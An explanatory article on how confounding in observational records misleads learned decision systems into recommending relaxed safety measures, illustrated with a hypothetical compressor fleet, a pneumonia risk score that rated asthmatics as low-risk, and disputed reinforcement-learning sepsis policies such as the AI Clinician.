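# Confounding in learned decision systems that recommend relaxing safety measures

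## How past protection misleads a model trained on records

A learned decision system is software that derives its recommendations from records of past cases instead of from rules that engineers or doctors wrote down. It may advise a plant on how often to inspect a compressor, when to overhaul it or how hard to cool a reactor, or advise a hospital on whom to admit to intensive care. Inspection, maintenance, alarms, cooling and intensive care are protective measures, which are things people do to lower the chance or severity of harm. A relaxation weakens such a measure, makes it less frequent or removes it. Relaxations save money, and many are sound because plants and hospitals protect some cases more than they need. But past records can make a protective measure look useless, or even harmful, because it was working or because the people who applied it knew which cases were dangerous.

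The records are nearly always observational data, which means that people or controllers chose the actions for their own reasons and not at random. A policy is a rule that maps what an operator knows about a case to an action, and the historical policy is the rule or habit, often unwritten, that assigned protection in the records. Wear prompts engineers to inspect a machine more often and also makes the machine fail more often. A common cause like this, called a confounder, makes the association between action and outcome differ from the action's effect. Statisticians call the result confounding, or confounding by indication when it arises because protection goes to the cases that people judge most dangerous. A hidden confounder is one that is missing from the records. Medicine has documented these problems far more thoroughly than industry has. The same logic applies to machines, but each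 plant would have to establish the size of its own error.

### Two questions that sound alike

Anyone with the logbook can count what happened to the machines that were inspected weekly. What would happen if the plant inspected all its machines weekly is a different question, because it includes machines that were not inspected weekly. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, makes the same distinction between association, which compares the risk in the treated with the risk in the untreated, and causation, which compares the risk if everybody had been treated with the risk if nobody had.

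Let A be the action that a case received and Y its outcome, with Y = 1 for harm. The risk among the cases that received action a is Pr(Y = 1 | A = a). The potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome a case would have under action a, whether or not it received that action, and the risk if every case received action a is Pr(Y(a) = 1). The first risk describes a different group of cases for each action, while the second always describes the whole population. The records hold at most one potential outcome per case. If a compressor was inspected weekly in March, for example, they don't show what would have happened that month under monthly inspection.

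Records can make a protective treatment look harmful. In an example from *Causal Inference*, aspirin halves the five-year risk of death, yet patients who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to people at high cardiovascular risk. A physician who mistook the higher death rate for an effect of aspirin would withhold it from her patients and, according to the textbook, could expect to be sued for malpractice.

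Work on industrial safety also draws this distinction. *AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), a position paper from the assurance company DNV, uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions: what is, what if we intervene, and what if we had acted differently. It places many machine-learning systems on the lowest rung. Some recent tools answer questions from the higher rungs, with an explicit warning. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for industrial equipment maintenance, calls the output of its what-if module "surrogate risk estimates, not proven causal effects". A decision to relax a protective measure depends above all on the risk without protection, meaning the chance of harm if the measure were absent, and records seldom contain this figure for the cases that matter most.

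### One thousand compressors

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 compressors, 800 sound and 200 worn. With weekly inspection, a sound unit has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and a worn unit has a 10% chance. With monthly inspection, the chances are 2% and 30%. More frequent inspection therefore helps every unit, especially the worn ones. The engineers know roughly which units are worn, so they put 90% of the sound units but only 10% of the worn ones on monthly inspection. They do not record wear in the database.

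| | Weekly inspection | Monthly inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Sound units | 80 units, 0.8 expected failures (1%) | 720 units, 14.4 expected failures (2%) |
| Worn units | 180 units, 18 expected failures (10%) | 20 units, 6 expected failures (30%) |
| All units, as the records show them | 260 units, 18.8 expected failures (7.2%) | 740 units, 20.4 expected failures (2.8%) |
| If the company set all 1,000 units to this interval | 28 expected failures (2.8%) | 76 expected failures (7.6%) |

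An analyst without the wear column sees only the third row, where the failure rate is 2.8% under monthly inspection and 7.2% under weekly. If the analyst reads this difference as an effect of inspection, inspecting less appears to prevent failures, and switching the whole fleet to monthly inspection should lower the failure rate from the present 3.9% to 2.8%. The switch would instead raise it to 7.6%, or from 39 failures a month to 76. Weekly inspection for everyone would lower the rate to 2.8%, which matches the recorded rate under monthly inspection only by coincidence.

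The reversal occurs because worn machines make up 180 of the 260 on weekly inspection but only 20 of the 740 on monthly inspection. The engineers allowed monthly inspection almost only for sound machines, so its recorded rate is 4.8 points lower than it would be if the whole fleet were inspected monthly. The recorded rate under weekly inspection is 4.4 points higher than it would be if the whole fleet were inspected weekly, because the worn machines are concentrated there.

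Relaxing a safety measure can still be reasonable. Moving the 80 sound units that are still inspected weekly to monthly inspection would add 0.8 failures a month, which may well be acceptable given the inspectors' time it would save. The same change for the 180 worn units would add 36 failures a month. Without a record of wear in the database, an analyst cannot tell the two proposals apart.

### Three routes to a wrong relaxation

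The simplest kind of model predicts harm from the state of the case and ignores protection, so it assigns low risk to cases that did well because they were heavily protected. Suppose the company starts recording wear and trains such a model. Under the engineers' habits, 24 of the 200 worn machines fail each month, so the model estimates their risk at 12%, which is correct as long as those habits last. A manager who reserves weekly inspection for machines above 15% would then move all the worn machines to monthly inspection, where their risk is 30%. If the engineers had watched every worn machine so closely that only 1% failed, the model would even have ranked worn machines as safer than sound ones, which fail at 1.9%.

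Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call such a figure a risk "under current care" and warn against giving less treatment to patients who score low on it, since adequate treatment may be the reason for the low score. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them intensively. A less obvious example is QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide who should start on statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later received the drug. This error can occur without confounding. It would arise even if the company had assigned inspections by coin toss, because the forecast averages over protected and unprotected cases, while the decision depends only on the unprotected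 ones.

Models that do include the protective measure as an input face confounding in the strict sense. In many plants, strong protection is the default and people grant exceptions. A site might let a crew skip an inspection only when the load is light, the weather is mild and the last readings were clean. Few failures follow the skipped inspections, so a model associates skipping with safety because its data leave out the restriction that made skipping safe. Training only on the relaxed cases does not help, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, because the people who happened to go untreated do not represent those for whom the decision is still open.

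In other settings, light protection is the default and people add to it when they see danger. Strong protection then goes to the worst cases, so it is correlated with bad outcomes. The PREDICT study in New Zealand built a model of cardiovascular risk from the primary-care records of more than 400,000 people. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes, has normal blood pressure and takes medication to lower it, and the model predicted a five-year risk of 11%. When they changed only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. The most likely explanation is a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include and which both led to the prescription and raised the risk. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives an example from driving. Road and weather conditions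 that no sensor logged affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident, so hard braking may look like a cause of crashes.

The compressor fleet shows both patterns, but which one matters more depends on the default inspection schedule. If nearly every machine is inspected weekly, the weekly group resembles the whole fleet, so its failure rate is close to what the fleet's would be under weekly inspection, while the small monthly group's rate is misleading. If nearly every machine is inspected monthly, the weekly group's rate is the misleading one.

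Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) describe the same selection in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*. They worked with a company that sells full-service maintenance contracts and sets the frequency of preventive maintenance before each contract starts. They note that the company might have known from experience that certain machines fail often without frequent maintenance, and prescribed more of it for them. Contracts with more maintenance would then cover machines that are more prone to failure. This is a plausible account of how such firms work, but the paper does not measure how much this practice distorted the recorded failures.

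### What has to hold before records can answer "what if"

Three assumptions connect the two kinds of risk. Let L stand for the recorded facts about a case, such as a machine's age, running hours and wear.

Consistency links the potential outcome to the one in the logbook. If A = a, then Y = Y(a), meaning that a case that had action a shows the outcome it would have if someone set action a. Consistency fails when one label covers several actions. *Causal Inference* uses the example of a heart transplant by surgeons of different skill. "Weekly inspection" could likewise be a ten-minute walk past the machine at one site and a vibration survey at another, and an average over the two would not predict the result of either. The textbook also assumes that one case's treatment does not alter another's outcome. Compressors that share a load would violate that assumption, because when one trips, the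 others have to take on its work.

Overlap, also called positivity, requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action under comparison: Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every l that occurs. In practice, a tiny chance is often not enough. *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions*, teaching material from Oxford's statistics department, gives a stricter version in which the probability of treatment stays between ε and 1 − ε for some ε > 0, which limits the variance of the estimate. A plant that protects its dangerous cases more reliably therefore has less data on what happens when they are unprotected. In the compressor fleet, the company's only evidence about worn machines on monthly inspection comes from 20 units with about six failures a month. If the engineers had put all the worn machines on weekly inspection, the 30% failure rate could not have been calculated from the records.

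Analysts can look for this gap by counting, but they do not always do so. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a treatment in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, though 11 were meant to help decide whether to start it.

The third assumption is that there is no hidden confounder, written Y(a) ⊥ A | L. Among cases with the same L, the action the historical policy chose must be independent (⊥) of the outcome that would follow from action a. This assumption is also called exchangeability or unconfoundedness. It holds for the compressors if L includes wear and fails otherwise. Nobody can verify it from the data because, as *Causal Inference* explains, the check would require the outcome under action a for cases that did not receive a. The textbook adds that recording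 more variables makes the assumption more believable but still not testable. Vanderschueren and colleagues state the same three assumptions for maintenance frequency and recommend asking the people who make the maintenance decisions whether the data contain everything they base those decisions on. That is probably the best check available, although it depends on people knowing how they decide.

If all three assumptions hold, an analyst can compare units within each level of L and average the results over the fleet. If wear is recorded, this method gives the correct figures for the compressor data, 7.6% and 2.8%.

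Maintenance usually involves a sequence of decisions, and each repair or postponement changes the machine's condition at the next one. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences, and industry has begun to study it for maintenance. *Planning or Learning* (2026), from Hitachi America's Industrial AI Lab, compares it with conventional planning for the upkeep of several bearings and finds that zero-failure behaviour is hard to enforce in the learned policies. The comparison used run-to-failure data, from bearings left in service until they broke, which largely avoids the influence of past protection present in ordinary plant logs.

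Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored records, without trying out any actions. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) stresses that this is a what-if estimate, though researchers often leave the necessary assumption unstated. There must be no hidden confounders at any decision, given the history up to that point. After any given history, the historical policy must also have sometimes taken each action that the new policy might take.

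A standard method reweights each recorded sequence by a product of ratios, one per decision. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the historical policy's. If a hidden factor puts every ratio off by 10% in the same direction, the product after 30 decisions is off by a factor of about 17. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They consider the assumption that decisions depended only on recorded information "almost always violated" where the historical policy is unknown, including in business operations and some automated systems, since software can also act on inputs that nobody logged. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the remedy as replacing every association in the learning process with its counterpart under intervention. For observational records, that replacement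 needs further assumptions, usually the three above.

### Why accuracy and more data leave the error in place

Adding more records reduces chance error but does not remove the bias. In the compressor example, a month of records puts the failure rate under weekly inspection 4.5 points above the rate under monthly inspection, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Records from a hundred times as many machines, with the same engineers and the same columns, would cut the standard error to 0.17. The estimate would still favour monthly inspection by about 4.5 points, although weekly inspection actually lowers the failure rate by 4.8 points.

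Predictive tests do not expose the bias either. A model that forecasts 2.8% for machines on monthly inspection and 7.2% for those on weekly inspection will stay accurate as long as the engineers keep assigning inspections the same way. It passes any test on held-out records because those come from the same historical policy. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *From algorithms to action*, make this argument about models that predict survival in cancer. Such models assume that doctors will keep deciding as before, yet they are meant to change those decisions. Larger datasets, more flexible algorithms and even accurate predictions for new patients therefore do not ensure that a model is useful for decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) likewise calls it potentially dangerous to build outcome models without regard to the historical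 policy.

Adding a column can help, as the wear column would in the compressor analysis. But modellers usually choose columns that improve accuracy, and a column can do that while making the model misleading about cause and effect. During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers used the records of more than 17 million British adults to study the risk of dying from the disease. In their model, current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think the model's other inputs, including respiratory disease, were probably partly consequences of smoking and so absorbed some of its harm. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but policy-makers did so anyway, and France came close to excluding smokers from its shielding measures, which would have denied protection to people who may have needed it. The number of defects found at the last service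 could distort a maintenance model in the same way, because it depends partly on how often the equipment was inspected.

Vanderschueren and colleagues used industrial data to test how selection affects an ordinary model. They took the machine characteristics from more than 4,000 real contracts, simulated the failures and overhauls each machine would have at every maintenance frequency, and varied how closely the assigned frequency depended on the type of machine. A standard neural network predicted well when the assignment was random and worse as the dependence grew stronger. With the frequencies the company had actually used, the network's schedules cost 11% more than the ideal ones, compared with 7% more for a method that corrected for selection. The difference is modest, and the simulation was a mild case. It had no hidden confounder, because the standard network's inputs included every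 characteristic that shaped the simulated outcomes. The network's errors most plausibly came from combinations of machine and frequency that were rare in training. More records of those combinations would have helped it, but they would not help a network that lacks the wear column.

For rare disasters, even the chance error stays large, because the failures that matter most hardly appear in any records. Agrell and colleagues conclude that ordinary data-driven methods are unsuitable for decisions about rare, high-consequence events. They recommend adding physical and causal knowledge, which engineers can use to simulate accidents that have never happened.

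## Hospital cases: a pneumonia risk score and learned sepsis treatments

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tried to use machine learning to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment relaxes a protective measure, but it avoids the expense of admission. Hospitals are also dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so patients who do not need to be admitted are safer at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. Rich Caruana had worked on the original study, so the paper is partly a first-hand account.

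### The asthma rule

The project compared several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. The usual measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors, reached 0.77. On another dataset the gap was about 0.02.

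The researchers also tried a program, described by Ambrosino and colleagues in 1995, that produced readable if-then rules. It found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This contradicts medical knowledge, but the pattern was in the data. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A score based on these records would have favoured sending home the patients the hospitals had protected most.

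The team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern and knew several ways to remove it. It could have retrained the networks without asthmatics or without the asthma column, or relabelled every asthmatic as a death, though relabelling would have confused care with death. The planned clinical trial of the networks did not go ahead because nobody could interpret them well enough to tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also given asthma a protective weight, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

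Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, using 46 facts about each, such as age, previous illnesses, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The model has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

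Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. A doctor can look at every curve. The model had the highest AUC of the five methods compared, 0.858, though logistic regression was close behind at 0.843.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team in the 1990s had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Risk was also lower for patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors seldom ordered it for people who looked healthy. Similarly, if technicians at a plant took extra readings only from machines that worried them, the absence of those readings would suggest that a machine had seemed fine.

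### The evidence for the intensive-care explanation

Caruana and colleagues present the intensive-care explanation as fact, but they report no test of it. They do not say what share of asthmatics went to intensive care, or compare death rates with and without it. The 46 facts describe patients' histories and condition around admission, not their later treatment. They also give no figure for their claim that asthmatics would be at much higher risk outside hospital.

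The explanation is plausible and comes from people close to the study, but other explanations would fit the same pattern. Asthmatics may see a doctor sooner because they watch their breathing, or doctors may diagnose pneumonia in them at a milder stage. Sending asthmatics home would be dangerous if intensive care kept their death rate down, but if they arrived with milder disease, some of them could safely have stayed at home.

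To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of the care each patient received, and some comparable asthmatics who did not receive intensive care. Caruana and colleagues point out that withholding care at random to obtain such data would usually be unethical. The case is good evidence that a model can learn a pattern that would be dangerous to act on, but without such data the cause of the pattern remains an inference. If the inference is right, the error was to treat patients' risk under current care as their risk without that protection, which can happen even when there is no confounding.

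### Editing a readable model

Caruana and colleagues propose fixing the model by editing its asthma term. An expert can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term is adjusted to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the overall level of the predictions.

Choosing the new value is harder. Setting the asthma term to zero gives an asthmatic the same predicted risk as any other patient with the same findings, which is still too low if asthmatics are at much higher risk without intensive care. The expert has to supply a positive value, because the records do not contain it. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 10.9% with the asthma term at zero. A term of −0.3 would make it 8.3%, and a term of +0.7 would make it 19.7%. The choice of value could determine whether the patient is sent home.

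Other inputs may carry part of the same signal. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, both related to asthma. If a developer deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, the model's terms for those two conditions can absorb some of asthma's apparent protective effect. Caruana and colleagues warn in general that adding or removing a feature changes the terms of related features. Editing the asthma term in the trained model avoids that change, but it doesn't remove any of the effect that the related terms had already absorbed.

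The method's greatest weakness is that an expert has to notice the error. Asthma stood out because its effect had the wrong sign. Another condition might triple the risk of death without treatment but raise it by only a fifth under intensive care. Its term in the model would be positive, as any doctor would expect, so nobody would edit it, even though it would understate the untreated risk by 60%. Accuracy tests might even discourage such edits, because an edited model will usually predict deaths under current care slightly less well.

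Caruana and colleagues state that their model "is not causal" and leave it to human experts to work out the reasons for its patterns. Engineers could read a failure model the same way. They would probably notice a term that lowers the predicted risk of failure when vibration is strong, although they would be less likely to notice a corrosion term that is positive but too small.

### Sepsis policies that hold back treatment

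The pneumonia score made one prediction per patient, but treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, requires a series of decisions. To raise blood pressure, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. But too much fluid can cause lung problems, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart, so a recommendation to treat less can be right.

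Most attempts to learn a better treatment policy use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Researchers divide each stay into steps, usually four hours long. At each step, the state summarises the patient's measurements, and the action is the combination of doses the doctors gave. A reward at the end records whether the patient survived. Researchers then use offline reinforcement learning to look for the action in each state that leads to the highest expected total reward.

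Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. They described patients with 47 features and defined 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was positive for survival and negative for death. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contained almost no untreated patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm had little evidence against minimal treatment.

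The bias can also favour more treatment. When Gottesman and colleagues had an algorithm decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than the doctors had used it. The algorithm could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were also options.

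The recommendations also depended on how Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into states. They sorted the measurements into 100 groups with a clustering algorithm that starts from random positions. When they reran it from four other starting positions, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, traced a bias against aggressive treatment to this grouping of patients into states. Their data covered 21,189 intensive-care stays with 335,703 recorded steps. The algorithm chose among 30 possible actions, with rewards of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. If severely ill patients and healthier ones fall into the same state, the healthier ones receive less treatment and survive more often.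 The confounder, severity of illness, is in the records, but the state definition discards it. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the two groups and recommends the lower dose for everyone in the state.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the measurements most strongly related to treatments, clinical condition and death. They combined the measurements into five weighted sums using canonical correlation analysis and divided the patients into 200 states. Patients with and without septic shock now fell into separate states more often. When they still shared a state, their vasopressor doses were more similar, which suggests that the states captured more of what doctors had considered.

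Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is partial. Some states remained mixed, and better grouping cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Their evidence is also indirect, since more uniform states do not prove that patients would do better under the resulting policy. Even after the change, the policy was closer overall to giving almost nothing than to what the doctors did. It did choose the largest fluid volumes for patients in septic shock more often than doctors had, but it chose the highest vasopressor doses less often.

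The method rated 69.9% of the doctors' actions as worse than its own recommendation, with 99% confidence. That confidence level accounts only for chance error, because Liu and colleagues calculated it by relearning the values from 100 random resamples of the patients, all of which contain the same bias. They add that doctors with knowledge that the algorithm lacks will probably achieve better results than it does, even if its estimates are higher for its own policy.

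Liu and colleagues also tried a second version of the reward, which counted each four-hour fall in a patient's predicted risk of death. The share of rejected actions fell to 64.0%, and the average recommended fluid volume dropped from 485 to 419 millilitres per step. Less fluid may be sensible for patients who no longer have sepsis. But the predicted risk comes from a model of patients under current care, so, like the pneumonia score, it can rate patients as low-risk because of the treatment they receive.

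### Confounding and actions that doctors rarely tried

Two errors can lead a policy to withhold treatment, and they need different remedies. Suppose that in one clinical state 200 patients received high doses and 45% of them died, while two received nothing and both survived. An algorithm that compares averages would recommend no treatment based on those two patients. If doctors had left them untreated for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival, the problem would only be a shortage of evidence, and more records of untreated patients would correct it. If there were no untreated patients, the algorithm would have to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues note that neural networks tend to overestimate the value of actions that are rare or absent in the training data.

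Now suppose that 100 patients in the state received no treatment and 10% of them died. Evidence is no longer scarce, but if doctors withheld treatment because these patients were visibly recovering, the comparison is confounded, and a million more records would not fix that. Adding a variable that captured the recovery would, though it would not supply the evidence missing in the first case. In practice the two errors often occur together, because the few severely ill patients who go untreated are unlikely to be typical.

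A common safeguard forbids actions that doctors seldom took in a given state. This limits extrapolation but does not address confounding, since the estimated effect of a frequent action can also be confounded. In a plant, an equivalent rule would stop a system from recommending an inspection interval that engineers had never used for that class of machine. It would still allow long intervals that engineers had used often, even if they had used them only on machines they trusted.

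### Why a never-treat policy can score well

Researchers cannot simply try out a sepsis policy on patients, so they rely on off-policy evaluation. Reweighting by a product of ratios, known as importance weighting, gives each recorded patient i the weight

wᵢ = Π π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where π_new(a | s) and π_old(a | s) are the new policy's and the doctors' probabilities of the recorded action a in state s. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the weighted estimate of the policy's value is Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy count for more, and the others for less.

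If the new policy picks a single action in each situation, a patient's weight drops to zero once the doctor's choice differs from the policy's. Only patients whose doctors' choices matched the policy at every step still count. For a policy of never treating, those are the patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they are mostly the least ill. When Gottesman and colleagues compared four policies in this way, never treating appeared to do better than the learned policy, random treatment and the doctors.

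A hypothetical example with a single decision shows when the weights correct for this selection and when they fail. Treatment cuts the death rate in severe cases from 80% to 40% and makes no difference in mild cases, where 5% of patients die. Doctors treat nearly all the severe cases.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Patients whom doctors left untreated | 720 | 4 | 724 |
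| Expected deaths among the untreated | 36 (5%) | 3.2 (80%) | 39.2 (5.4%) |
| Weight of each untreated patient, if the state includes severity | 1.11 | 50 | |
| Expected deaths if nobody received treatment | 40 | 160 | 200 (20%) |

If the state includes severity, the four untreated severe cases are weighted to represent all 200, and the estimated death rate with no treatment is 20% on average. If the state leaves severity out, all 724 untreated patients have the same weight, and the estimate is 5.4%. About 12.2% of patients die under the doctors' actual practice, so leaving severity out makes never treating seem to cut mortality by more than half, when it would raise it by almost two-thirds. Even with severity recorded, the estimate for severe cases depends on four patients, and if doctors had treated them too, the overall estimate would be 5%.

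A low effective sample size is a sign of this weakness and a reason to distrust the estimate. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, calculate it as (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². In the example, when severity is recorded, the 724 untreated patients are equivalent to only about 92 equally weighted ones. When severity is left out, the effective sample size is the full 724, even though the estimate is badly wrong. A high effective sample size therefore does not indicate whether there are hidden confounders.

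Real sepsis data leave even fewer usable patients, because the learned policy can disagree with the doctors at each further decision. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action kept only 167. Evaluating a less rigid policy can keep more patients. Sun and Tang mixed each learned policy with the doctors' own habits, giving the recommended action 90% of the weight, so that a single disagreement doesn't exclude a patient. The results then apply to the mixture rather than to the learned policy itself.

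Some studies plot the death rate against the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave, but this check can also mislead. Deaths are usually lowest where the gap is zero, which looks like support for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for policies that recommend random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends low doses will tend to match doctors' doses for the patients who survive.

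Evaluating policies with a learned model of how patients respond to treatment gave steadier but far too optimistic estimates. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 5% per step over 13 steps, the doctors' death rate of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30. A value of 50 would mean that nobody died, yet some of the model's estimates reached 70. Converting a policy's score back into a death rate is a simple check that can expose such errors. A plant could similarly convert a maintenance policy's score into failures per year.

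### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It uses 750 states, four-hour steps and 25 actions, with a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The team built the model 500 times and estimated that its best policy would do much better than the doctors had. Three of the five had also worked on the Gottesman paper, so the team knew how difficult it is to evaluate such a policy.

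Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They argued that the evaluation ignores patients for whom the AI Clinician and the doctors disagree. The doctors' score includes the patients who died despite good care, but a learned policy can keep these deaths out of its own score by recommending something other than what the doctors did in difficult cases.

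Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% had died, while the estimated value of the best learned policy corresponded to a death rate of about 30%. For one patient they examined, the policy advised no treatment even though the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period.

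Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reply that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients and cannot fairly be compared with the other scores. They deny that the same problem explains the AI Clinician's score. A strong bias towards untreated patients, they argue, would have led the system to recommend neither vasopressor nor fluid, but on average it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. They also object that Jeter and colleagues tested a different model on a small part of the data and drew conclusions from one unusual patient.

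The reply argues persuasively that the rebuilt model cannot show how the original behaves. The higher vasopressor doses are also evidence against a general bias towards doing nothing, but they do not show that the AI Clinician's score is sound. The estimator that favoured the zero-drug policy by selecting healthy patients also evaluates the AI Clinician on a selected group, the patients whose doctors happened to act as it recommends. If those doctors had reasons that the 750 states leave out, the score will be biased in a direction that is hard to predict. Komorowski and colleagues accept that their estimator and its confidence interval may be biased.

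The AI Clinician's developers offer two further defences. First, they restricted the system to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time; in the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Second, when the developers simulated patients under the doctors' policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in reality. This close match confirms that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' policy, but it is little evidence of what would happen under a new one.

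Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve such measurements can reduce long-term survival, and that trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in mortality. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, evaluated only on past records and not ready for use with patients.

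### How fixed time steps distort cause and effect

Jeter and colleagues raised another objection that has since gained support. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug, and the pressure can recover, all within four hours. The summary of that period may then show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, as if the doctor had treated a stable patient. Jeter and colleagues worried that a policy might learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

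The opposite error is also possible. Among patients who look equally stable in the summary, those who received vasopressors are sicker and will die more often, so the drug will look harmful. The original records showed the drop in blood pressure, but summarizing them by time step would have hidden it and introduced confounding by indication. A plant log could have the same flaw if it combined a day's average temperature with a note that operators had increased the cooling.

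Sun and Tang avoid this mix-up by pairing the measurements from one period with the treatment given in the next. They also compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, using the same patients and learning procedure for each. Nearly all the earlier studies they list had used four hours. The ranking depended on the learning set-up, and in one of the two set-ups, policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. However, shorter steps make estimates of a policy's performance less stable, because every decision adds a ratio to the importance weight, and an 80-hour stay contains 80 one-hour decisions but only 20 four-hour decisions.

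Simulations published in 2026 strengthen the case against fixed time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* finds that resampling irregularly timed decisions to a regular schedule can produce policies that work only on that schedule. An earlier version, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), reports tests on a grid navigation task and a standard diabetes simulator. Offline reinforcement learning did significantly worse in live use when its training data had been resampled. The paper proposes three causes: resampling creates sequences of events that never happened, distorts expectations about timing and lets errors accumulate across decisions.

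The true result of a policy is known in a simulator, so the researchers could check whether off-policy evaluation would have detected the damage. Standard methods could miss it when the evaluation data had been resampled in the same way, which might lead a hospital to start a clinical trial too early. Neither simulator modelled sepsis, so the size of the error for sepsis is unknown. Sun and Tang's comparison uses real sepsis records, but it also relies on off-policy evaluation of resampled data and could have the same problem.

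### How the vasopressin study dealt with confounding

In a more recent study called OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used data from more than 14,000 patients to examine when to add vasopressin, a vasopressor, for patients in septic shock. They estimated that following the learned policy would have reduced the odds of death by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the study's checks on three outside datasets and its many sensitivity analyses, but question whether the benefit is causal.

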